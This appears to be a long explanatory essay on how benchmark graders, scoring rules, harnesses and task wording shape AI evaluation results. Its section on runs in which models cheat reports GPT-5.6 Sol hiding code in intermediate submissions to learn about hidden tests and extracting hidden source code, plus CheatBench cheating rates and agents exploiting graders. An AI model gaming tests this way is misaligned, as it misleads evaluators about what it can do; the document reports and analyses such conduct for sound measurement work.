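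The grader's error rates on SWE-bench Pro seem to differ between models too. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve ran ten model configurations three times on each of 30 random tasks and had a language model judge the patches. SWE-bench Pro's grader rejected correct work 24% of the time and accepted wrong work 8.5% of the time. At those rates, a model that solved every task would score 76%, and a model that scored 80.3% would have a true success rate of 106%. At least one of the rates must therefore be wrong for the model that did score 80.3%. The 30 tasks may not represent all 731, and the judging model makes mistakes. A model that retrieves the published repair will also rarely fail an overly strict test, so the grader rejects its correct work less often than other models'. Datacurve makes a competing benchmark, DeepSWE, for which it reported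 rates of 1.1% and 0.3%.

Published error figures often have the wrong denominator for the formula. The 82 flawed problems in SWE-bench Verified are 16.4% of its problems, but *a* is a share of correct attempts. The SWE-ABS figure of 20% is a share of accepted patches, but *b* is a share of incorrect ones. Suppose a model has an observed score of 75% and a fifth of its passes are wrong. Then 60% of its attempts are correct passes and 15% are wrong passes. If the grader never rejects correct work, 40% of all attempts are incorrect, and the grader accepted 15 out of every 40 of them. That makes *b* 37.5%, almost twice the published figure.

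To estimate the rates properly, experts can judge a sample of attempts without seeing the grader's verdicts. Even a fairly large sample gives only a rough correction, so it is usually better to repair the grader than to correct the score. For example, if the grader rejected 15 of 100 correct attempts, the 95% confidence interval for *a* runs from about 9% to 23%. With an observed score of 69% and *b* fixed at 5%, the true success rate could be anywhere from 74% to 89%.

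### Five checks before release

An author can find most of these faults before publishing a task. The checks below start with the one that takes the least effort, and the earlier checks need to be rerun after any change to the instructions or the grader.

1. Run a reference solution, which must pass.
2. Run an agent that does nothing, which must fail.
3. Give an independent expert only the instructions, and grade the result.
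4. Grade several different correct solutions, all of which must pass.
5. Read failed attempts and decide whether each failure was the model's fault.

The reference solution shows that something can pass the grader, but the task may still be unfair, because the solution's author knows what the grader checks. In *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, Bercovich (2026) draws on his experience as a reviewer for Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents do by typing commands. He watches for reference solutions that go straight to the answer without first running any command that could reveal the problem. Such a solution may rely on knowledge that the model has no way of getting.

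Running the do-nothing agent would have exposed the flaw in τ-bench within minutes. An author should also try other agents that should fail, such as one that lists every possible answer. Zhu and colleagues found that this also worked on τ-bench. Bercovich suggests telling an agent to cheat and seeing whether it succeeds. He cites an audit of five benchmarks in which agents could pass more than 15% of the tasks by exploiting the grader or its environment.

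The pylint task would pass both of these checks, because the original repair passes the tests and an agent that changes nothing fails them. The third check would probably expose the fault, because an expert who had read only the user's request would have no reason to name the function `get_annotation`. The expert must not have seen the tests or the reference solution, since a missing requirement is hard to notice once you know it. OpenAI's engineers could see both when they reviewed SWE-bench Pro, which helps with spotting a mismatch but isn't the same as trying to do the task.

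Experts are expensive, so some authors use an AI agent instead. In *A Matter of TASTE*, Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) generate tasks automatically and check that each is solvable by giving an agent hints from the reference solution. The hints are the correct actions, shuffled and with some details removed. If the agent succeeds, the task is possible. But the hints may supply something that the instructions should have contained, so this check cannot replace a solver who has only the instructions.

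The fourth check looks for false rejections directly. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) applied it to 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a set of coding tasks for training models. Two AI systems looked for requirements that the tests enforced but the instructions didn't state. A task counted as faulty only if its tests rejected an alternative solution. The audit found 1,091 faulty tasks, or 48%, although the two systems disagreed about 128 of them.

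Tests that check results reject fewer correct solutions than tests that check methods. Bercovich describes a task about file permissions with two sets of tests. One set checked whether the right people could do the right things. The other inspected the permission settings directly, so it could reject an arrangement that worked. For the pylint task, a better test would run the diagram tool and look for the types in its output. The instructions would then have to specify the format, because the user asked only for "something like" `a : String`.

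Task authors should also grade some plausible wrong solutions, but the stricter tests that result can reject valid solutions if the instructions are ambiguous. *TestJack* (2026) found that the instructions for 29 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE left out at least one requirement. In one task, the instructions didn't make clear how a log window should behave at the start when automatic scrolling was off. The official tests checked only the case with scrolling on, where both readings gave the same result, so the ambiguity didn't affect grading. A new test of the other case, based on the reference solution, would have failed every attempt that *TestJack* examined.

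Reading failed attempts comes last because models must have tried the task first. Bercovich runs agents in batches of five and looks for what their failures have in common. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* shows why this is worth doing even after a careful review of the task. Its first audit examined the instructions and tests and flagged 161 tasks. In a second audit, a language model read attempts by four agents and attributed each failure to the model or the task. This audit flagged 54 tasks, 39 of which the first had not flagged.

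Successful attempts are also worth reading. Jain read them and found that models were retrieving repairs. Zhu and colleagues became suspicious of one task in a cybersecurity benchmark because agents kept passing it. The task was to make a website contact a server, but the agents had found a way to contact the server directly.

### Does a complete specification give the answer away?

Adding every missing requirement to a task may remove what made it difficult. The blogger jonathanpgabor, in *Maybe benchmarks should be broken?*, asked GPT-5 mini to write a minimal version of Git, a program that tracks changes to files. The result passed his simple tests but let users save and modify files outside the project's folder, which is dangerous. A stronger model, GPT-5.2-Codex, also allowed this in 75% of runs. His instructions hadn't forbidden it, so a test for it would have been unfair by the usual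 standard. Adding the rule to the instructions would have made the test fair, but the model would no longer have had to identify the danger on its own. He concludes that task authors should leave out some requirements that a human developer would find obvious.

The concern is realistic. The SWE-Gym audit included 588 attempts to repair faulty tasks by adding a missing requirement. Only 184 of them produced a task that passed the audit without the addition giving away the solution. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* also found long lists of requirements that largely copied the reference solution.

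Wu, in *Hard Benchmarks Should Not Become Coding Tricks*, answers by distinguishing between hiding the answer and hiding the question. His example is a task that asks an agent to model photosynthesis in a leaf. Plant scientists use several defensible sets of equations, but the grader accepted results from only one. Wu proposed naming the family of models but not the equations and constants, because finding those was the scientific part of the work. The agent would still have to make the equations work, but it would no longer have to guess which scientific approach the task's author preferred. His rule is to give as little context as possible while still making the target unique.

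This works well for the leaf model and for the pylint task, where the function's name has little to do with the difficulty. The right choice is less clear for the Git program. Its missing rule belongs in the instructions if competent developers disagree about it, but solvers can be expected to work it out if any competent developer would have thought of it. One reader of the blog post suggested that a reasonable developer might leave that protection for a later version, especially without knowing what the program was for.

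The third check can decide such cases. If five experienced developers work from the instructions alone and all protect files outside the folder, the test is fair without extra wording. If only two do, the author should add an explanation of what the program is for, for example that strangers will use it on their own computers, and give the revised instructions to five new developers. The explanation makes the danger easier to foresee without mentioning it. Some benchmarks leave tasks vague on purpose to see what models will assume, but they also need evidence of what competent people would have assumed.

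## Scoring rules that change the result on the same tasks

Even if the grader makes no mistakes, someone has to turn its verdicts into a score by deciding which attempts count, how many attempts each system gets and whether unfinished work earns anything. Each decision redefines success, as the 1.2 coefficient did in the Beijing half marathon when it kept the fastest robot from winning the title.

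### Time horizons and the reliability level

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task that a model is expected to complete half the time, where length means how long the task takes a human, not how long the model works.

To estimate it, METR gives a model six runs at each task and fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the time a person needs for a task, the model's estimated chance of success is

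*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and *b* determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. An 80% horizon comes from the same runs and the same curve, at the point where *p* is 0.8.

The two horizons can be far apart. The Decoder's headline *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* refers to a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes on METR's older set of tasks. The 80% horizon was 27 minutes. These two points imply a *b* of about 0.58, which means that success declines very gradually as tasks get longer. On this curve, Claude would complete 71% of one-hour tasks and 43% of eight-hour tasks.

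The reliability level can also change which model is ahead. On the older set, METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a 50% horizon of 173 minutes, compared with 289 for Claude. But its 80% horizon was 32 minutes, slightly longer than Claude's. The confidence intervals at 50% overlap, so neither order is certain.

Someone who wants to leave a model unsupervised might want a 99% success rate. Extending Claude's curve that far gives a horizon of about seven seconds, but that figure reflects the shape of the curve more than Claude's ability. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because they would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and would be sensitive to broken ones. If one task in a hundred is impossible, even a perfect model can score at most 99%.

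METR times only successful human attempts, which is also a scoring rule. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that accounting for failed human attempts raises models' horizons by 28–47%. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A rule that shifts all models by a similar factor has little effect on a trend, but it matters a great deal to someone asking whether a model can do a day's work.

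### Runs in which the model cheats

In June 2026, METR (2026) published three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from the same evaluation. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task disallows. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

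The 50% horizon depends on what happens to those runs:

- counted as failures, which is METR's standard rule: about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours)
- left out: about 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours)
- counted as successes: more than 270 hours

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest figure puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks.

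To see where the spread comes from, suppose a model makes ten runs at long tasks, with three honest successes, three honest failures and four cases of cheating. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the judge drops those runs and 70% if cheating counts as success. Going from 30% to 70% multiplies the odds of success by about 5.4. If the odds rose that much at every task length, and success fell with task length as gradually as it does for Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon would become about 18 times longer. Sol's horizon became at least 24 times longer.

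Each rule depends on an assumption about what the model would have done without cheating. Counting the cheating runs as failures assumes the model could not have done the task honestly, and counting them as successes assumes it could. Leaving them out assumes the remaining runs are representative, which is doubtful if a model tends to cheat when it is stuck. Leaving them out also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. An upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work, so that estimate puts almost no practical limit on how long the horizon could be.

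METR considers none of the three figures robust. They depend too much on how well METR detected cheating and how it treated the runs where it found any, and METR can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its tasks. It also thinks that the prompts and a task's exact wording can affect how often a model cheats. METR judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. OpenAI supplied those scores and had to approve the post, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

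METR's standard rule suits someone who wants usable work, because a program that passes the tests without doing the task is no use to them. It is less suitable for someone assessing whether a model is dangerous, since a model that cheated may also have been able to do the task. The best remedy is to close the loophole and run the task again, as Cursor did for SWE-bench Pro when it blocked access to published fixes. If that isn't possible, a report should give the result under more than one rule and the number of runs affected.

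The choice of rule also affects some models much more than others. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* describes CheatBench, a test from the Center for AI Safety. Claude Opus 5.5 had an 11% probability of cheating on it, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 had 39% and Grok had 78%. CheatBench has its own tasks and definitions, so these rates don't apply to METR's tasks. But differences this large mean that a change in the rule could reorder a leaderboard, and a trend across successive models could change slope because newer ones cheat more.

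METR published a further update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Longer tasks should make strong models easier to measure, but METR will still need a rule for scoring runs in which the models cheat.

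### Two harnesses for the same games

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the aim. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline, so it is not the share of games won. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, although people can solve all of them.

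In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on its semi-private games with two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises long conversations to save space (compaction).

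The two best scores come from different reasoning settings. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. The gap between harnesses ranges from 36 points at that setting to about 81 at the "low" setting. With reasoning set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, well above its best result with the Standard harness. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

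ARC Prize uses the two scores for different purposes. The Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it. ARC Prize now reports both scores, with labels, and doesn't claim that either one makes Astra an artificial general intelligence.

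OpenAI prefers the provider's own settings because they are closer to how people use its products. Its July post reported that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. With retained reasoning and compaction, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it needed about a sixth as much output.

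Both positions are reasonable, but they support different claims, and neither harness measures the model alone. A buyer who will use Astra in OpenAI's software should look at the 99.9% figure. A researcher comparing companies needs a common harness, though it can still favour a model whose training happens to suit it.

Comparing scores from different harnesses can mislead. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists 99.9% for Astra beside 7.8% for Sol and states in a footnote that Astra used OpenAI's harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and acknowledges that the site's own launch coverage repeated the comparison without a warning. When both models use the Standard harness, Astra leads by 54.9 points. The other 37.2 points of the published gap come from changing Astra's harness and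 reasoning setting. Astra is much better than Sol at these games, but the published comparison exaggerates the difference.

Changing the software around a model doesn't always matter this much. When METR moved to a new testing system, it ran five models on the old tasks in both systems. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 289 minutes in one system and 270 in the other, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 122 and 164. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in each estimate. Memory probably matters more in ARC-AGI-3, where a player learns the rules from its earlier moves.

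### More attempts and larger budgets

A model with a 70% chance of success on each try has, by the earlier formula for repeated tries, a 97.3% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries and a 34.3% chance of succeeding every time. But real benchmarks contain some tasks that a model can nearly always do and others it can never do, so extra tries help less than the formula implies.

On SRE-Bench, which tests working out what a program does without its source code, OpenAI reports that Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in a single attempt and 68.7% within four. If Sol had a 55.9% chance at every task on every attempt, four attempts would have raised its score to 96.2%. Instead, it kept failing most of the tasks it failed on the first attempt.

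METR found a similar pattern with GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was then about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Even unlimited retries would leave about a third of them unsolved. The 50% success rate here mostly reflects which tasks the model can do.

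Counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds is useful only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded. That is easy in formal mathematics, where a program can check a proof. FrontierMath Erdős uses such a program, and its results show how much the score can depend on the rules for attempts and budgets.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark of 68 conjectures that Paul Erdős posed or liked, all unsolved in August 2026. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose them for their interest and difficulty. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language for proofs. The announcement reports that five models each had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%, and the other four models solved none.

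Astra's score could easily have been three. During the same run, it disproved Erdős's conjecture number 1, which he posed in 1931 at the age of 18 and called perhaps his first serious problem. Epoch AI left the disproof out because it cost $405 at Astra's real prices, which put it over budget. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in a footnote to *FrontierMath Erdős* that OpenAI had not yet published those prices, so the harness charged Astra's work at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which were about half as high. Leaving the disproof out follows the stated budget, but it doesn't fully correct the error. When Astra had spent $300, its budget tool showed only about $160, and Astra might have worked differently if the tool had shown the true figure.

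Epoch AI also made further attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and varying setups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five conjectures at least once.

| Conjecture | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The costs suggest that the three extra solutions came from the higher budget more than from repeated attempts. Every recorded solution to 74 and 126 cost less than $300, and every solution to the other three cost more. If Epoch AI had applied the $300 limit to all these attempts, the count would still have been two. Repeated attempts also mattered once the limit was higher, since Astra failed in two of its three attempts at each of 548 and 571.

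All these attempts cost more than $220,000, or at least $44,000 for each conjecture solved. Adamczewski and Bloom estimate about $10,000 per solution under the benchmark's own rules. Astra also failed in 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures. Epoch AI stresses that five out of 68 is not a benchmark score, because the attempts did not all follow the same protocol and some conjectures got more attempts than others.

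Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, gives an even larger number. It lists 17 conjectures as solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in a large release of proofs by OpenAI that month. That count includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI and at any cost, so it isn't a score for any model, but it shows how quickly a benchmark of unsolved problems can become outdated.

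Even the denominator of 68 reflects a choice to count related conjectures separately. Three of the conjectures give different values (5, 6 and 7) for the minimum number of colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. Proving any one would disprove the other two, so a single result could settle three items and add 4.4 percentage points, which is more than Astra's entire official score.

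There is also no standard rule for attempts on unsolved problems. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes another of its benchmarks, which runs each model four times on every problem and limits each run to a million tokens (pieces of text) of output. Percentages from the two benchmarks therefore can't be compared, even though the same organisation produced both.

### Partial credit

A long task can be scored with partial credit for each completed step, or with credit only for finishing the whole task. Suppose a task has ten steps of equal value, and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others. Its average score is 90% with partial credit, but only about 35% (0.9¹⁰) if it must get every step right.

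*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports both kinds of score for agents that operate a desktop computer. It has 108 tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim from receipts, bank records and an old report while new emails arrive. The grader checks an average of 27 points per task. Claude Opus 4.8, in its best configuration, completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%.

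Completed tasks contribute 20.6 points to that partial score. The other 34.2 points come from the 79.4% of tasks that Claude didn't finish, on which it earned an average of 43% of the credit. The ten-step example would be a poor guide here because Claude did some tasks perfectly and went badly wrong on others. An agent that passed each of 27 checks independently with a probability of 54.8% would almost never complete a task.

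The scoring rule can also reverse the ranking of two models. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 18.2% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%, but GPT-5.5 had the higher partial score, 49.5% to 48.9%. GPT-5.5 got further on the tasks it left unfinished, earning 42% of the credit on them compared with Claude's 38%. Partial scoring counts that progress, although the 0.6-point gap is too small to make GPT-5.5 a clear winner.

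OSWorld 2.0 introduced partial credit because a pass/fail rule gives the same zero to an agent that achieves nothing and one that only forgets a final check. Knowing the difference is valuable to a developer. But a finance office will send back an expense claim with the wrong amount even if every other field is correct, so completion is the better measure for someone who wants to delegate the work. In the paper's comparison by task length, no model completed any of the longest tasks, which take people more than 163 minutes, but partial scores stayed high.

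Mixing the two scores can suggest an enormous improvement. OpenAI gives GPT-6 Astra 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, but this is a partial score, from a later release of the benchmark and only the tasks that work offline. Comparing it with Claude Opus 4.8's completion rate of 20.6% does not show that completion rates more than tripled. A much fairer comparison is with Claude Opus 5, which has a partial score of 70.2% in the same table, on the same release and subset.

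Other reports on the benchmark differ in less visible ways. *RSIAgent* (2026) also uses the 82-task offline subset, and counts one task as zero because a setup failure left it without a valid score. This lowers the result by at most 1.2 points. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) uses all 108 tasks but lets the agent type commands as well as click. It also uses a Qwen model to judge the open-ended parts and play the user, whereas *OSWorld 2.0* used Claude Sonnet 4.6. Those choices could matter more, because model judges account for about 12% of the total score.

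### What to report with a score

Before comparing two results, a reader needs to know every choice that could have changed them. The table lists the lines a score report should contain, filled in for Astra's official result on FrontierMath Erdős. A time horizon needs one more line for the reliability level, and a result from the best of several settings needs one for the number of settings the tester tried.

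| Line | Astra on FrontierMath Erdős |
|---|---|
| Tasks | 68 conjectures, unsolved in August 2026, three of which are rival answers to one question |
| Model and harness | Pre-release GPT-6 Astra in Epoch AI's harness, with mathematical software and an offline library of papers, but no internet |
| Attempts | One per conjecture |
| Budget | $300 and 72 hours per attempt, at Astra's actual prices |
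| Credit | Full credit for a proof or disproof that passes the checker, and none for partial progress |
| Rule-breaking | The checker rejects a proof that alters the conjecture or assumes the result, and the conjecture counts as unsolved |
| Exclusions | A disproof of conjecture 1 in the same run, which cost $405 |
| Result | 2 of 68 (2.9%), with a standard error of about 2 percentage points |
| Results under other rules | 5 of 68 across all attempts, at a cost of more than $220,000 |

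## How people and models read the same wording

A good score report lists the rules behind a result, but it can't show whether everyone understood the task in the same way. Researchers can measure this with surveys by putting differently worded questions to similar groups of people. In the AI Impacts surveys, the forecast date for machines mastering every occupation was more than sixty years later than the date for machines mastering every task. The organisers had thought the two questions were very similar.

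### Every task or every occupation

In the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues asked most respondents about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked a smaller group about the "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines can be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Grace, Stewart and colleagues repeated both questions in autumn 2023 (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). In that survey, both definitions included instructions to ignore work such as jury service, where being human is itself an advantage, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

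| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 in the whole survey | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 in the whole survey | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 1,714 for tasks, 774 for occupations | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The sample size for 2022 comes from the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. To get the dates, the researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50%, so the dates are not those of the median respondent.

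The gap is surprising because occupations consist largely of tasks. Once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation too, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. The gap also appears early in the forecast. In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 for tasks and by 2037 for occupations. Counting from 2023, respondents placed the date for occupations about 3.5 times as far away as the date for tasks at the 10% level, and 3.9 times at the 50% level.

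Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the task question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Suppose a respondent sees an 80% chance that all occupations will be automated by 2116 if science continues undisrupted. Disruption alone would reduce this to 50% only if the respondent gave it a 37.5% chance of preventing automation. That is high, but some people may find it plausible over 93 years.

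The occupation question also came at the end of a series. Respondents first estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. The most common answers were in computing and mathematics (91) and in science (77). Someone who has just thought of a very difficult job will naturally give a late date. "Every task" includes the work of that job too, but nothing in the task question brings it to mind.

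Respondents may also have thought of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical work. The 2016 results suggest that this is at most part of the explanation, because AI research involves little physical work and respondents still expected its automation to come decades later than that of "every task". North American respondents expected machines to do every task in 74 years, but expected the automation of AI researchers to take about 124. For Asian respondents, the figures were 30 and 109 years. Asian respondents also expected the automation of AI researchers about five years later than that of all occupations. These two forecasts are inconsistent if AI research is an occupation, though small samples could explain a difference of that size.

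Finally, some respondents may have forecast when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instruction. Even people who study these surveys have read the question both ways, so a respondent answering quickly could easily misread it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says the 2023 estimate for full automation "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) describes the 2016 question as "worded to be logically equivalent" to the task question.

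A future survey could test these explanations by changing one thing at a time. For example, it could ask half the respondents the occupation question without the series of jobs before it. A separate test could give both questions the same instruction about disruption. Until someone does this, neither date is a safe estimate of when machines will be able to do all human work.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

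A forecast can also change when the definition stays the same. The AI Impacts surveys asked half the respondents how many years it would take for a milestone to have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being feasible. They asked the other half for the probability that it would be feasible within a fixed number of years. The two versions should agree, because someone who expects a 50% chance in 40 years should also answer 50% when asked about 40 years. In 2016, the median answer for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 40 years, but the median probability given for 40 years was 30%.

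The effect has persisted. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) found in a 2019 survey that asking for years rather than probabilities made timelines 57% shorter. In 2023, forecasts from people who gave years reached a 50% chance after 17 years, while forecasts from those who gave probabilities reached it after 34. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight.

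This makes a single survey's date less informative than it looks. The two versions differ by 17 years, more than the 13-year change in the combined forecast between 2022 and 2023. The change over time is still meaningful, because both surveys combined the versions in the same way. Even the later of the two 2023 figures was earlier than the combined figure for 2022. But a newspaper that reported only one version could have made the time remaining look half or twice as long.

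The pattern is less clear for narrower tasks. The assessor who scored the 2016 forecasts in 2023 compared the two versions for ten tasks. Asking for a probability gave a later forecast for five tasks, the same forecast for three and an earlier one for two. Even two similar tasks about songs gave opposite results. Asking for a probability gave a later forecast for a top-forty hit, since the median respondent expected an even chance in 10 years but the median probability at 10 years was only 27.5%. It gave an earlier forecast for a song that could pass as Taylor Swift's.

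Ten tasks are too few to show whether the wording makes a difference. If it made none, and each of the seven tasks that changed was equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as five to two would occur about 45% of the time. Anyone who publishes a forecast for a single task should therefore ask the question both ways and report the answers separately.

### Definitions of human-level AI

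Forecasters often use one term, such as "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), for milestones of different difficulty. A survey before 2016 defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The 2016 definition requires machines to be better and cheaper at everything. Grace and colleagues pointed out that the easier definition should produce earlier predicted dates, other things being equal.

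The 2019 survey shows how hard it is to confirm this. Zhang and colleagues asked new respondents about "human-level" machine intelligence, which requires machines to outperform the median paid worker on more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. This milestone is easier than the 2016 one in several ways, since it leaves out up to a tenth of the tasks and does not require machines to be cheaper. But when Zhang and colleagues combined each survey's answers by the same method, the new respondents' forecast was 2060, two years later than the 2016 forecast for the harder milestone.

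They also put the harder 2016 definition to 49 people who had taken part in the earlier survey. This group forecast 2076, 16 years later than the other 2019 group's forecast for the easier milestone. The difference in definitions may explain the gap, but the groups were also made up of different people. Three years earlier, the returning group had forecast 2062 for the same harder milestone, although a change of that size could be due to chance in such a small group.

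Different people can also give very different dates for the same definition. In 2016, respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected high-level machine intelligence 44 years earlier than those who had studied in North America. Forecasts also depend on when the survey is run, as the shift between 2022 and 2023 shows.

These effects make the gap between popular AGI forecasts hard to interpret. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, prediction markets and models based on trends in computing power put AGI in the 2030s, while the 2023 survey gives 2047. The survey's milestone is demanding, and a looser definition would probably bring the date forward. But the markets also had two more years of AI progress to take into account, and they draw on different forecasters and combine their views differently. To measure how much of the gap comes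 from the definition, someone would have to give both definitions to the same kind of people in the same month.

### How models fill the gaps

AI models also have to decide what an incomplete instruction means. Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) began the systematic study of this with very simple tasks in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*. Each sentence in their test has two features, such as an animal and an outdoor location in "The duck is in the canyon". The participant sees one sentence labelled X and another labelled Y, then must label a third, but the examples don't show which feature determines the label.

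When the instructions named the feature, people were almost always right, and the best models were close behind. When the instructions withheld it, people and models generally scored about 50%, the same as guessing. The exception was a task whose hidden feature was negation. People got every answer right, apparently because they all assumed that the word "not" mattered, but the models' answers didn't reflect that assumption. A task author who tests a wording only on people could miss a gap like this.

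Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, study much longer tasks. They start with complete tasks from existing benchmarks and take information out. A language model divides the instructions into small pieces and classifies each as part of the goal, a constraint, an input or the context. It then scores how badly the task needs each piece (criticality) and how easily an agent could guess it (guessability), using 0, 0.5 or 1. The priority for removal is

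priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

An essential piece that nobody could guess scores 1, and a piece that is easy to guess scores 0. The software can delete a piece or replace it with something vague, such as "the file".

Pu and colleagues then run agents on each altered task to test whether the removed information matters. If every attempt fails, they call the information critical. If the agents reliably succeed, they must have been able to work out what was missing. The trials also reveal alterations that produce a different but complete task. For example, removing the age range from a request for all users aged 18 to 34 leaves a clear request for all users.

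The final set contains 285 altered tasks, which agents can attempt with or without a simulated user who answers questions about the missing pieces. On 100 tasks that involve using software tools, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in three attempts on 47% without the user and 78% with the user. It had solved all the original tasks because Pu and colleagues kept only those that it and two other models could solve. They also chose half of the altered tasks because agents had always failed them, which partly explains a score near 50%. Because this selection affects the initial drop, the gain from asking is more informative.

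That gain depends on whether the model asks questions. On altered tasks from SWE-bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 79% without a user and GPT-5.2 scored 69%. With a user available, Sonnet asked questions in 11% of its attempts and stayed at 79%, while GPT-5.2 asked in 81% and rose to 91%. The description of the user can also change how many questions a model asks. In 300 attempts at the tool-use tasks, Sonnet asked 266 questions when its instructions described a user waiting to answer, but 124 when they described a busy executive.

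### Six vague versions of the same task

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates the effects of different gaps in a task's specification. It has 48 tasks that agents do with software tools, plus six vague versions of each, in which the goal, context or a constraint is ambiguous or missing. Five models each worked in four harnesses, with three attempts at every version, for 20,160 runs in total. The grader applied the complete specification even when the agent had not seen all of it. A run succeeded only if the agent finished the work and obeyed every constraint.

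| Version | Example of the change | Finished the work | Obeyed the constraints | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | None | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | Asks for a suitable summary of a file instead of a line count | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | Identifies the file but not the result wanted | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | Mentions available sources for a sales report, but not which is authoritative | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
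| Context missing | Gives no guidance on sources or on how to submit the report | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraint ambiguous | Bans clearly secret material, but presents restricted tools as resources | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraint missing | Leaves out the ban | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

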